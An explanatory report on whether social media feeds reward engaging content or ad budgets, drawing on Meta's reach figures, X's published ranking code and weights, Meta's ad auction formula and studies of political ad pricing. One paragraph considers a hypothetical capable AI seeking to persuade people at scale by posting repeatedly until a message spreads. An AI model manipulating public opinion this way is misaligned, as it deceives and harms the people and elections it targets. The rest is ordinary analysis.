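# Whether algorithmic feeds reward content quality over ad budget in winning reach

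## The question and the three main answers

A social media feed is the list of posts a person scrolls through in an app such as Facebook, Instagram or TikTok. Software called a recommender picks and orders the posts, mixing those from accounts the person follows with posts from strangers and advertisements. The apps are mostly free because advertisers pay for them. *Explaining social media marketing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that US social media advertising brought in $117.7 billion in 2025, more than search advertising. Campaign strategists, marketers and social scientists disagree about how many people a post can reach in a feed when nobody pays to promote it.

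### From friends' posts to recommended posts

Through most of the 2010s, Facebook and Instagram mainly showed people what their friends had posted. TikTok, which came to the United States in 2018, has a main feed called For You that instead offers videos from accounts the viewer does not follow, ranked by predicted interest. Other large platforms copied it (DiResta, Kleinfeld and Treadwell, *How to Engage with New Media*, 2026). Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, added Reels, a format for short videos by strangers, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. A post that reaches someone who does not follow its author, as these videos do, is called an out-of-network post.

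The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained the causes of the change in its antitrust ruling, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Smartphones and cheap mobile data had made video easy to watch anywhere, and better AI could search billions of posts for the one most likely to interest a given person. Friend lists had become outdated and people had moved their conversations into private messages, so Meta was running short of friends' posts to show. In a Meta experiment, Instagram users with Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app than a control group without it. Showing Facebook users 20% more or less content from friends left their time there almost unchanged. By January 2025, Americans spent 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on friends' content. The court ruled for Meta, and the case is on appeal, according to MLex's *Meta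 urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case* (2026).

Views show a similar pattern to time. In the second quarter of 2026, recommended posts from strangers made up 36.6% of views in the US Facebook feed and friends' posts made up 20.2%, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), which excludes ads. Most of the other views went to groups people had joined and to pages and people they followed. Five years earlier, 57% of the posts people saw came from family and friends, according to Facebook's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021). Recommendations made up only 10.7% of views at the end of 2021, according to The Cryptonomist, and 31.9% in the third quarter of 2024, according to Meta. They reached 39.0% in the first quarter of 2026 before falling to 36.6% in the second. Meta warns that changes in its methods make comparisons over time imperfect,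 but those changes probably don't explain a threefold increase.

### Organic, paid and hidden paid reach

Organic reach is the number of people who see a post without anyone paying the platform to show it. Paid reach is the number who see a post because someone bought the placement. Platforms sell placements through an ad auction, which automatically decides which ad fills a slot and at what price. Advertisers commonly compare prices by CPM, the price of a thousand impressions. An impression is one showing of a post or ad. At a CPM of ten dollars, a million dollars buys a hundred million impressions but reaches fewer people, because some see the ad several times. Twitter sold its first Promoted Tweets on this basis in April 2010, and they looked just like ordinary posts, as Rijo notes.

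A post can have both unpaid and paid reach. Brands increasingly let creators publish posts, then pay the platform to spread the ones that do well. eMarketer's *Meta Trends & Statistics* (2026) forecasts that US-style "amplification" of creators' posts will cost advertisers $14.15 billion in 2027, as much as creators will earn from sponsored content that year.

Hidden paid reach consists of views that look organic but result from payments made outside the platform's advertising tools to posters, page owners or sellers of engagement. A creator who promotes songs for a fee told Michigan Public (2026) that record labels and marketing agencies often explicitly ask creators not to disclose the payment, and that disclosure is thought to hurt a post's performance. Meta counts a post as an ad only if it gained distribution through Facebook's advertising tools, so it would count a secretly sponsored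 post as organic. Figures for organic reach are therefore an upper limit on the reach of content that no one paid to promote.

The word "quality" has two meanings in this debate. Nanyang Technological University's *The End of Social Media?* (2026) tells marketers that content quality now matters more than follower counts, and suggests that they judge posts by views and organic reach. Quality in that sense is close to engagement, which is anything viewers do with a post that the platform can record, such as watching, liking, replying or sharing. The other meaning is merit, which is how good, true or useful content is by some standard other than engagement. Engagement and merit can differ widely. Karten's *How the DNC won the FYP* (2026) describes a five-word insult aimed at an adviser to President Trump, which drew more than 59 million views for the Democratic Party's official X account in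 2026.

### Views, people reached and people persuaded

Claims of success on social media usually rest on views, which are easy to accumulate. Facebook counts a view when a post covers at least half the screen for a quarter of a second. Someone who sees the same post every morning for a week counts as seven views but one viewer, according to Meta. The Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's governing body, got over 13 billion views, more than the number of people on Earth, in the 2026 election cycle, according to Karten.

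Counting people has drawbacks too. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) objected that Facebook ranked popular content by viewers alone, which ignores how often each person saw it. A post can also reach a large audience and still be a tiny share of what people see overall. According to Meta, the most widely seen Facebook post in the United States in the second quarter of 2026 reached 38.9 million accounts, yet the top twenty posts together made up about 0.03% of feed views.

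Neither number measures how many people changed their minds. Nanyang Technological University warns that a post may spread because of a joke or a popular song and do nothing for the brand behind it. WNYC's *Campaigns are embracing influencers, but internet stardom doesn't always win votes* (2026) reports that courting influencers had brought mixed results in key political races by the summer of 2026.

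### Engaging content beats budgets

After the US midterm elections of November 2026, Parker Butler wrote that this was the election in which "organic attention overtook paid media as an electoral force". Butler directed digital rapid response for Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign and is now managing partner of Luminary Strategies, an agency that grew out of that work, according to Creator Economy Live's *How Kamala's Campaign Went Viral with Parker Butler*. Karten, who quotes Butler, adds that algorithms now work much like targeted ads, and that there is no limit to how visible organic content can be if its makers know how to move people.

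The growth of recommended posts gives this view some support. Advertisers pay platforms to find people who will respond to a message, and a recommender does the same for an ordinary post at no charge. But Butler's phrase "electoral force" is a claim about votes, which view counts cannot establish. Butler also runs an agency in this line of work. Campaigns still treated advertising as valuable. Political ad spending neared $12 billion in the midterms, as Katz (2026) reports in *Political Ad Spending Nears $12 Billion*, although much of it went to television rather than feeds.

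### Distribution is scarce and largely bought

Many marketers hold nearly the opposite view. Bradford (2025), in *Why organic reach is tanking again (and how smart brands are adapting)*, describes feeds as "ad machines" whose owners give away a little organic reach and then "shrink it so you'll pay to play". Matt Britton, in *Why Facebook Just Eradicated Influencer Marketing as We Knew It*, writes that business pages' organic reach is often below 5%, and closer to 2% in some sectors. Brands used to get around this by paying influencers, whose posts still spread freely. Britton argues that this route is closing too and that distribution now "belongs to the platform".

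The argument's claim about scarcity is easier to establish than its claim that platforms deliberately hold back unpaid posts to sell ads. People have limited time, and every ad takes a slot that an organic post could have filled. On the second claim, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Meta had no reason to suppress content that brings users in, and that Reels, which Meta promoted heavily, carried fewer ads than the rest of the feed. But the court was considering posts from friends, not company pages. Meta might lose few users by hiding a shoe brand's posts, and the brand might then buy ads.

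Meta's published figures show that posts from the pages and people users follow rose from 11.2% of organic views in the third quarter of 2024 to 14.8% in the second quarter of 2026, while friends' posts fell by a third. If a typical business page lost reach over that period, competition from other pages could explain the loss without throttling. But the figures leave out ads, so they cannot show whether advertising took views from organic posts as a whole.

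### Luck and existing audiences decide

The sociologist Duncan Watts and colleagues have argued that success of this kind is hard to predict from the content at all. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, a study on which Watts was an author, treat success as a mixture of skill and luck:

s = f(q) + ε

Here s is the success of a post, q is its "skill", and ε is chance. Skill has a very broad meaning that takes in every stable advantage of the post or its author. The authors then ask how much success still varies among posts of equal skill:

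F = E[Var(S | Q)] / Var(S) = 1 − R²

R² is the fraction of the variation in success that an ideal model could predict beforehand. Skill decides nearly everything if F is close to 0, and luck does if F is close to 1.

The team tested how accurate real predictions could be on 852 million tweets containing links from February 2015. They tried to predict how many retweets each would get, using only information available before it was posted. Fewer than 3% of the tweets drew ten or more retweets. Features of the content, such as its subject, its source and the past performance of the same link, gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, including the number of followers, brought it close to 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets on the user's last 200 tweets raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 in a subset with fuller data. Everything else the team added made little difference.

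So the author's record predicted far more than the content did, and more than half of the variation remained unexplained. It is debatable how much of the unexplained variation is luck. A topic label and a web domain are crude measures of whether a post is funny or moving, and Martin and colleagues accept that better features might predict more. But they think much of the gap is true randomness, because one coarse measure did almost as well as their full model. An author's past success also reflects both talent and an existing audience, and the study does not separate the two. Retweets in 2015 travelled mainly from followers to their own followers, so a feed that recommends strangers' posts may depend less on who already has an audience.

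Experiments can test the role of luck more directly. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) cites one by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which the same content reached very different levels of popularity in separate, independent groups. The paper also suggests that a post's growth is easier to predict once it has begun to spread, since each further stage of the spread improves the forecast.

### Possible reach and reliable reach

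Butler and Watts disagree less than they appear to, because the question of whether unfunded content can win contains two claims. The first is that some unfunded content wins mass reach, which a single clear example can prove. The second is that a given actor can win mass reach reliably, and proving that requires a record of the actor's attempts, including the failures. Lists of popular posts and accounts of winning campaigns leave the failures out. For example, Meta counted 139.4 million US viewers for the Facebook page of David J Harris Jr. in the second quarter of 2026, more than for the Fox News page. That figure does not show how many similar pages found no audience, or what any of them spent.

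Posting more can narrow the gap between the two claims. If each post independently has a chance p of reaching a mass audience, the chance that at least one of n posts does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, a thousand posts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three thousand give 95%. But real posts are not independent. The Twitter results suggest that the odds differ greatly between accounts, so an unknown account might post thousands of times at much worse odds.

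Companies can also use money to narrow the gap in another way. Nanyang Technological University advises them to publish many organic posts, see which ones become popular and then pay to amplify those. They still cannot predict which post will become popular, but they can buy a large audience for the one that does.

An AI system without money would lack that last step. This matters for AI risk because the difficulty of reaching people may limit AI persuasion more than the difficulty of writing messages. If mass reach has to be bought, a capable AI that wanted to persuade people at scale would need funds first. If unfunded posts succeed only now and then, it could keep posting at little cost until something spread, but it would have little control over which message spread or when. It would need reliable reach to get a chosen message to a mass audience before a particular vote.

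## What published ranking code shows

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommender's code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Twitter released the first version in March 2023, and X updated it in September 2025. In January 2026, X opened a second repository with a rewritten system. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* noted at the time that this release appeared to leave out the weights for each kind of engagement. X added them on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

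In the published formula, an ordinary post's rank does not depend on what its author spends on ads. But the formula uses predictions from a model that outsiders cannot fully inspect, and several steps before or after it favor authors who already have followers.

### Finding and filtering posts

Each time someone opens the For You feed, X's software gathers a few thousand posts and cuts them down to 35, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code. A store called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the viewer follows. A machine-learning system called Phoenix searches for promising posts from everyone else.

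xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the official description of the May release, explains how that search works. One neural network turns what X knows about the viewer, including past engagement, into a list of numbers, u. A second network turns each post into a list of the same length, p. The system multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results:

match = u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … + uₙpₙ

The search keeps the posts with the highest totals. If it and X's other sources all miss a stranger's post, that post never gets a ranking score, however much the viewer would have liked it. In the code as of early December 2026, a post's first like gave the system one more way to find it for strangers, and its 32nd like added another. Someone with a few dozen loyal followers therefore starts ahead of someone with none.

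Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen and posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted. Further checks after ranking remove spam, violent posts and similar material. In the August code, 26 of these checks applied only to authors the viewer did not follow. Some used a spam detector that X had tuned to catch as much spam as possible, which meant it also caught more innocent posts. A post could therefore reach its author's followers but not strangers, even if nobody at X had singled the author out. By December the feed also took only original posts from strangers, so a witty reply to a famous account's post could not spread this way.

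### The weighted sum

Phoenix also does the ranking. Its ranking model uses the same type of neural network as Grok, the chatbot model made by Musk's company xAI. For each post, it predicts how likely this particular viewer is to like it, reply, copy the link, mute the author and so on. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

In *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), the marketing agency Foreground Digital copied the August weights from X's configuration file. The trade press gave the same values for the main actions, for example in Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026). The December column below comes from a reading of the code X released at the start of that month.

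| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Replying, when author and viewer follow each other | 20 | 20 |
| Sending the post in a private message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
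| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

In August an ordinary reply or a quote had a weight of 5, a repost 1, and a visit to the author's profile 0.

The weights multiply predicted probabilities, and the sum contains no count of likes or reports a post has already received. Many people misread the weights after the August release, when a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes because the report weight of 234 is 468 times the like weight of 0.5. According to a comment in the code, the weights also allow for how common each action is. Reports are so rare that they would hardly affect the score without a large weight. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.001% chance of reporting it, then under the August weights the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.002.

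For the same reason, a thousand bought likes would not add a thousand times the like weight to a post's score. They might still help the post indirectly, by opening the extra search routes or by affecting what the model later predicts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that coordinated reports could likewise do harm through moderation or future training.

Consider two posts competing for a place in one person's feed. The viewer has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 0.1% chance of copying its link and a 0.1% chance of choosing "not interested". For post B the chances are 4%, 0.5% and 0.05%. With the December weights, and ignoring all other actions, the scores are:

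A: 0.708 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.001 − 55.72 × 0.001 ≈ 0.035

B: 0.708 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.005 − 55.72 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.100

Post B scores almost three times as high as Post A, although the viewer is far less likely to like it. The August weights rank the posts in the same order, with scores of about 0.027 for A and 0.098 for B. But a small rise in the chance of "not interested", from 0.05% to 0.17%, would bring B's score down to A's. A post may lose rank in this way when it is shown to people it doesn't suit, even if the people it does suit like it as much as before.

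Neither sum has a term for the author's ad budget or the post's merit. A true or useful post therefore gains only if its truth or usefulness changes what viewers are likely to do. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You* describes research in which the content of X's feed departed from users' stated values.

### How often the weights change

These weights change often, so anyone who designs posts around them has to keep up. The weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The like weight rose faster in proportion, so the penalty shrank relative to likes. A 1% chance of "not interested" offset about an 86% chance of a like in August and about a 79% chance in December.

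Older weights differed more. According to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, the 2023 release gave a weight of 75 to a reply that the post's author then engaged with, 150 times the weight of a like, and about −369 to a report. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute said that platforms tend to adjust such weights often, and that Twitter had already changed its file once since publishing it. The institute welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it lets people improve their own feeds.

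### Repeated authors, strangers and mutual followers

The weighted sum is not the final score. In the August code, X reduced the scores of authors who appeared more than once among the posts competing for a feed. An author's best post kept its full score, the next kept 62.5%, the one after that 43.75%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%. These figures fit a simple rule, where k is the post's place among the author's own posts:

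multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ⁻¹

The reduction applies within a single feed request, so if an account publishes ten posts in a burst, they compete with one another and each extra post helps less. An account can mostly avoid this by spreading its posts through the day.

X also multiplied the score of every out-of-network post by 0.75, so a stranger's post needed a score only one third higher to rank level with a followed account's original post. If post B came from a stranger, its score would fall from 0.100 to 0.075, still twice that of post A. It would fall just below post A, to 0.033, only if it were also its author's third post in the same request.

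The gap is much wider for posts that tend to get replies. When author and viewer follow each other, an original post gets a bonus of 15 on top of the usual reply weight of 5. If a viewer has a 2% chance of replying, the reply term is worth 0.40 for a mutual follower's post. For a stranger's post it is worth 0.10, or 0.075 after the out-of-network reduction, so the mutual follower gets more than five times as much from the same chance of a reply. An outsider would therefore do better with posts that people want to pass on than with posts that prompt replies.

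X then reordered the top posts to avoid showing too many similar ones together. It rescaled negative total scores to a narrow range just above zero, which placed those posts below all others.

### Where advertisements come in

A separate module in X's software inserts ads into the feed and keeps them away from sensitive content, according to xAI's description. In the August code, it ran after the software had ranked ordinary posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the module identified which of those posts were safe to put beside an ad and could reorder them so that each ad appeared next to safe ones.

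Advertising can therefore move an organic post up or down slightly, but doubling a campaign's budget does not raise the ranking score of the company's unpaid posts. This supports part of Butler's case. Money could still have indirect effects, such as through paid badges or followers gained from earlier ads, who would see later posts without the score reduction applied to accounts they don't follow.

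### Trial showings for new posts

A recommender that shows only posts it predicts will do well gathers little data on newcomers. X addresses this by giving some posts a trial. In the August code, a post qualified if it had fewer than 1,000 impressions and its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. The software could pick one qualifying post per feed and raise its score to about the level of the fifteenth or sixteenth place, near the middle of the 35-place feed.

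By early December X had widened the scheme to accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers and limited it to new, original posts. Each post's trial ended after two hours or 200 views. X showed these posts only to people who read the language they were written in, and early likes helped decide which post got the place.

An unknown author therefore has some chance of reaching strangers without spending anything. The size of that chance is unclear because the code does not show how many posts compete for each place or how often a trial leads to wider reach. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 50,000 followers also brought in much stronger competitors. An account with 40,000 followers can collect early likes within minutes, while a new account may have nobody to like its posts. The change probably helped mid-sized accounts more than the smallest ones.

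Two hundred views is also a small sample. If viewers decide independently, and 7% of them would like one post and 5% another, the posts would get 14 and 10 likes on average. But the weaker post would do at least as well as the stronger one more than a fifth of the time. Rare actions are even harder to judge. If one viewer in 200 would copy a post's link, there is a 37% chance that nobody copies it during the trial. A good post by an unknown author can easily fail through bad luck alone, which fits Martin and colleagues' view that much of the variation in success is random.

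### An independent audit of X's code

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), researchers at the University of St. Gallen, published a code-level audit of X in November. Such work is rare, and in a review they cite, only one of 176 algorithm audits had inspected source code directly, and that one dealt with news apps. Their audit covers the older repository, as updated in September 2025, because X's help pages still referred to it and they had begun before the new one appeared. It therefore cannot confirm the weights published in August 2026.

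The older release contains about 615,000 lines of code, so reading all of it was impractical. Bekavac and Mayer began with the finished feed and worked backwards, tracing each decision to the software and data behind it. At every step they checked whether the code could run as part of the current feed. They recorded a dead end wherever a decision depended on something X had not released.

They also graded each component by how much an outsider could learn about it:

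- Some components were fully public, such as the rule that removed posts more than 48 hours old.
- Others had public logic but private settings, such as the reduction for strangers' posts, which was 0.75 by default but could take another value on the live site.
- For the ranking models, the code showed only that X called them and what they returned.
- A few items appeared by name alone, such as an internal table of "evergreen" posts.

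The audit follows one reply through the system. Its author has a paid badge, and the viewer it is scored for does not follow that author. About 35 sources could supply strangers' posts. An external model then predicted 15 kinds of engagement. With the default settings, the reply lost a quarter of its score for coming from a stranger and a quarter of the remainder for being a reply, which left 56.25%.

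That percentage was one of the few firm numbers available. All 30 ranking weights defaulted to zero, and X kept the real values elsewhere. Most could be set anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000. The code therefore showed which actions X predicted but not which ones it rewarded, so it was compatible with almost any policy on what should spread.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends. Those that matter most for reach concern the ranking models, the ranking weights and the labels that X had begun using Grok to give posts. If X switched this feature on, it could remove posts that Grok labeled as spam, gore, adult content or violence. Grok also labeled posts as "low quality" or "slop", but the release did not define either term or include the instructions given to the model. An author whose posts stopped spreading could not tell from the code whether one of these labels was the cause.

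Grok also labeled posts as politically left, right or neutral. The released code did not use this label in ranking, though it could record how many posts of each kind a viewer had seen. Bekavac and Mayer could not determine whether other X software used those counts.

Their check for code that no longer runs mattered because the repository still contained parts of the 2023 system, which referred to 36 settings that no longer existed. They included filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Someone who skipped the check could have reported, based on code the feed no longer used, that X was hiding its rivals' posts. Many popular guides to "beating the algorithm" draw on isolated snippets like these.

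### Trained models and manual choices

The August release filled one of the largest gaps by providing actual ranking weights for the new system. The predictions that those weights multiply are still much harder to check. Phoenix learns from records of user activity on X, and its behavior depends on millions or billions of trained values rather than on rules written by a programmer. In May, X released a small working version of the model with just two layers. Outsiders can use it to see how the parts fit together, but its predictions may not match those of the full system.

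xAI says that it has removed every hand-made feature from the system and that the model learns relevance from users' engagement histories. Such a model could still learn that posts from well-known accounts get more likes, and so rate an identical post lower when it comes from a little-known account. Engaging content would then not compete on equal terms. A preference for well-known accounts would not appear in the code, but researchers could look for it by giving the full model matched posts that differ only in their author.

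Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (Leibniz-HBI) in Hamburg, made a related argument about politics. He contends that X no longer needs to write a political preference into its code, because the model has learned to associate anger with sustained attention, and that this favors populist and right-wing posts. The mechanism is plausible, but Wiedemann gave an expert opinion on the January release and did not test the model.

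People at a platform can also intervene in ways that leave little trace in published code. Posts in X's "evergreen" table, for example, could gain extra routes into feeds, including across national borders. The release did not reveal whether software or an employee chose the posts, and the code would look the same either way. The new routes were off by default, and Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether X had turned them on.

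Private switches raise similar doubts about the newer code. On 19 November 2026 X added labels for posts that press people to reply, share or click. X says a post labeled as fishing for replies gets no credit for predicted replies. That would narrow the gap between engagement and merit a little by making an easy tactic less useful. By early December X's software was looking up these labels for the top 200 candidate posts in each feed. But the last switch needed to apply them was missing from the public code, so outsiders could not confirm that the penalty was in force.

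The published code may also differ from the code that X runs. On 15 July 2026, Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to compare it with the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). That comparison would settle more than further releases could. Even then, the code would show how X ranks posts but not how views are divided between large and small accounts, which depends on what people post and how others respond.

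### What other platforms say about their ranking

Other large platforms describe their recommenders in words. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* (2026) explains that several machine-learning models jointly choose the suggested posts in Facebook's feed, which may come from pages and groups the viewer does not follow. It says the models and the information they use change frequently. Meta says the goal is to show people posts they will find valuable, whether or not they already know the source. This description could fit a feed that is open to unknown authors or one that rarely shows them.

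In a 2023 post titled *Instagram Ranking Explained*, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, listed the main predictions used to rank Reels, including whether a viewer would share a video, watch it to the end or like it. This is the same general method as X's, but the post didn't give the weights, so nobody outside the company could use it to work out which of two videos would rank higher.

YouTube has put more emphasis on satisfaction. Cristos Goodrow, then its vice president of engineering, wrote in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that the company had moved from counting clicks to counting viewing time, and then added surveys in which viewers rate videos from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counted as "valued watchtime". A model estimated how viewers who had not filled in a survey would have answered. These ratings reflect quality better than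 clicks do, though a viewer can give five stars to a false video.

TikTok has made the strongest public claim that unknown authors can win reach. In *How TikTok recommends videos #ForYou* (2020), the company wrote that neither an account's follower count nor its past successes were direct factors in recommendation. It said the system gave more weight to signs of strong interest, such as watching a longer video to the end. But it acknowledged that accounts with more followers were likely to get more views, because their followers supply an audience. A system that ignores follower counts can still favor popular accounts if early viewers' responses help decide which videos it shows to more people.

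## What money buys in a feed

Platforms sell some places in a feed, so advertisers can appear there without winning a ranking contest like X's. Ads still compete for those places, and a platform's predictions of how people will respond help decide which ads win and what they cost. The same budget therefore buys far more reach for some messages than for others. Money also enters feeds less openly, through paid account badges and payments to people who post.

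### How Meta's ad auction works

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram starts by choosing a goal, an audience, a budget and a schedule. The goal might be clicks, app installs or showing the ad to as many people as possible. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, the advertiser can also set a bid, the most it will pay for each result. Many advertisers set only a budget and let Meta's software bid for them.

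When a place for an ad comes up in someone's feed, Meta collects the ads whose chosen audience includes that person. It gives each ad a "total value score" and shows the one with the highest score, as Instagram explains to its users. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) gives the formula:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

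The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a given person will do what the advertiser wants, such as install an app. The quality score reflects feedback from people who saw or hid the ad, and signs of low quality such as sensational language or pleas for likes.

Suppose two companies are advertising apps, and their ads have equal quality scores. Company A bids $10 per install, and Company B bids $25. Meta's model estimates that a particular viewer has a 2% chance of installing A's app and a 0.6% chance of installing B's.

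A: 10 × 0.02 = 0.20

B: 25 × 0.006 = 0.15

A wins the place, although B offered two and a half times as much per install. B would have to bid more than $33 to beat A. (These figures keep the arithmetic simple. A value of 20 cents for one impression is equivalent to $200 per thousand, far above the prices that real campaigns have paid.)

Many ad auctions charge the winner just enough to beat the runner-up. Under that rule, A would pay 15 cents for this impression, or $7.50 per expected install. A's action rate lowers its cost per install, while a quality score 0.03 higher than B's would lower the price of the impression itself to 12 cents.

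Facebook has also told advertisers that "we subsidize relevant ads in auctions", so these ads often cost less and get more results (quoted in Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019, *Ad Delivery Algorithms*). Both budget and engagement therefore matter. An advertiser needs a budget to enter the auction, but pays more for each result if the ad is dull.

Advertisers cannot check the calculation, because Meta's software sets all three values and does not disclose them. Meta also raises or lowers bids on housing, job and credit ads to reach groups that would otherwise see too few of the ads, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*.

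Better predictions also get advertisers more results from the same budget. Meta (2026) reports that a larger ranking model, launched on Instagram in late 2025, raised ad clicks by 5% and purchases or other conversions by 3% among the users it covered. AI progress has therefore helped advertisers as well as people who post for free.

### Testing who sees a political ad

The auction favors relevant ads, which is awkward for political campaigns because they often want to reach people who disagree with them. Ali and colleagues spent $13,700 on Facebook ads to measure the effect. They copied ads from real campaigns, mainly those of Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, and ran them from one account at the same time with the same targeting.

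Facebook tells advertisers which regions their viewers live in but not which party they support. The team therefore used North Carolina's public voter records to build an audience of Democrats from one set of regions and Republicans from the others, so that a viewer's region revealed the viewer's party. They built a second audience with the regions swapped, in case the regions themselves made a difference.

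Democrats made up more than 65% of the people who saw the Democratic ads and less than 40% of those who saw the Republican ones. They made up 47% of those who saw neutral ads that encouraged people to vote. The advertiser had asked for the same audience each time, so Facebook's delivery software produced the difference.

In a second set of tests, the team compared prices. They targeted users Facebook had categorized as likely to engage with conservative content, and asked Facebook to reach as many of them as possible. A thousand impressions cost $15.39 for the Sanders ad and $10.98 for the Trump ad. On the first day, 4,772 people saw the Sanders ad and 7,588 saw the Trump ad. The pattern reversed among liberal users. Neutral ads cost about the same for both groups, at $12.07 for liberals and $12.65 for conservatives.

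Viewers may have responded differently to the two ads, and Facebook's software may have learned from their responses. To test this, the team made three ads that looked identical to users but appeared to Facebook's software to link to the Trump campaign's site, the Sanders campaign's site or a neutral one. The differences in audience and price remained, so Facebook must have judged the ads at least partly on content alone, before any viewer had reacted.

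However, the team found no skew when it targeted people who had donated to campaigns. The effect was strongest for small budgets, because the software starts with the people it rates as most relevant. The tests date from 2019, and Meta has changed its models many times since.

In an experiment reported in *The Cost of Reach*, Votta and colleagues worked with three parties during the 2022 Dutch municipal elections to place 135 ads through the parties' official accounts. The ads had the same text, images and daily budgets, and targeted nine audiences. Parties sometimes paid less to reach the people most relevant to them, but not as consistently as the researchers had expected. One party paid about 9% to 11% less than the others per thousand people reached. Women, people with less education and people aged 18 to 24 cost more to reach.

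The ads were identical, so the difference between parties must have come from the accounts behind them or from how Meta's software matched those accounts to viewers. An account's history can therefore affect the price of its ads, much as an author's record helped predict how far tweets spread in the study by Martin and colleagues. But a 10% gap is small compared with the differences in campaign budgets.

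### What real campaigns got for their money

Studies of real campaigns cover many more ads but cannot hold everything else constant. In *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*, Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2023) analyzed 81,549 ads from the 2021 German federal election. The parties spent €9.8 million on these ads and received more than 1.1 billion impressions.

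The average ad got 127 impressions per euro. Ads from the Greens averaged 36, those from the pro-business Free Democrats (FDP) 182, and those from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) 203, more than five times the Greens' average. Bär and colleagues conclude that Meta's delivery software favored populist parties.

The raw gap probably overstates the software's effect, because the parties also made different choices. Ads with narrower targeting tended to get fewer impressions per euro. About 18 additional exclusions, such as leaving out people who work for certain employers, were associated with 68 fewer impressions per euro. But ads aimed only at women or only at men got around 40 more than ads aimed at everyone, other things being equal. How long an ad ran and when it started also mattered.

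Data from a larger study of the 2024 European Parliament elections show no sign of a general discount for populists. In *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) collected more than 110,000 ads by 453 parties and 968 candidates in 25 countries. Populist parties accounted for 25% of the spending but only 21% of the impressions, so they paid roughly a quarter more per impression than other parties. This comparison does not adjust for country or targeting, and populists may have bought more ads where ads were expensive.

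The study mainly examined who saw the ads. Among ads that did not target either sex, those from populist parties reached more men, even after adjustments for content, timing, country and the ages the party had targeted. The gap between men's and women's shares of the audience was 6.2 percentage points wider for populist ads, which means about three more men in every hundred viewers. The study suggests that Meta's software may have learned who usually responds to such parties and shown the ads to more of them. An unmeasured difference between the ads could also explain part of the gap.

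In India, Facebook charged the governing Bharatiya Janata Party less for ads than its rivals in nine of ten elections, according to an analysis cited in the University of Auckland's *Who decides which political ads you see online?* (2026). A party whose supporters already engage with its posts may get cheaper ads as well as more organic reach.

These differences would matter in a close race. But a campaign that pays 40% more per impression can get the same number of impressions by spending 40% more, while someone whose organic posts fail to spread has no simple remedy.

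### The price of 100 million impressions

The same studies show what mass reach has cost. For the two European elections, the table divides total spending by total impressions.

| Ads | Price per thousand impressions | Price of 100 million impressions |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament election, 2024 | about €3.30 | about €330,000 |
| German federal election, 2021 | about €8.90 | about €890,000 |
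| Neutral US test ads, 2019 | $12.07 to $12.65 | $1.2 to $1.3 million |
| Sanders test ads shown to conservatives, 2019 | $15.39 | $1.5 million |

Prices in 2026 may differ from these. Ads are sold by auction, so prices rise when many advertisers compete for the same people, as before Christmas or a major election. They also vary widely by country. But the table gives the right order of magnitude. Showing something 100 million times costs about as much as a house or a few houses, which is little for a national party or a large company but far too much for most individuals.

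The number of people reached is smaller than the number of impressions. In the 2024 European data, ads received over 7 billion impressions and 5 billion unique views, so a person who saw an ad saw it about 1.4 times on average. Many people also saw several ads from the same party. In Switzerland, political ads on Meta's platforms drew 560 million impressions between 2021 and 2025, or about 100 for each of the country's 5.6 million voters, according to figures in *The Direct Democracy Paradox* (Capozzi, 2025).

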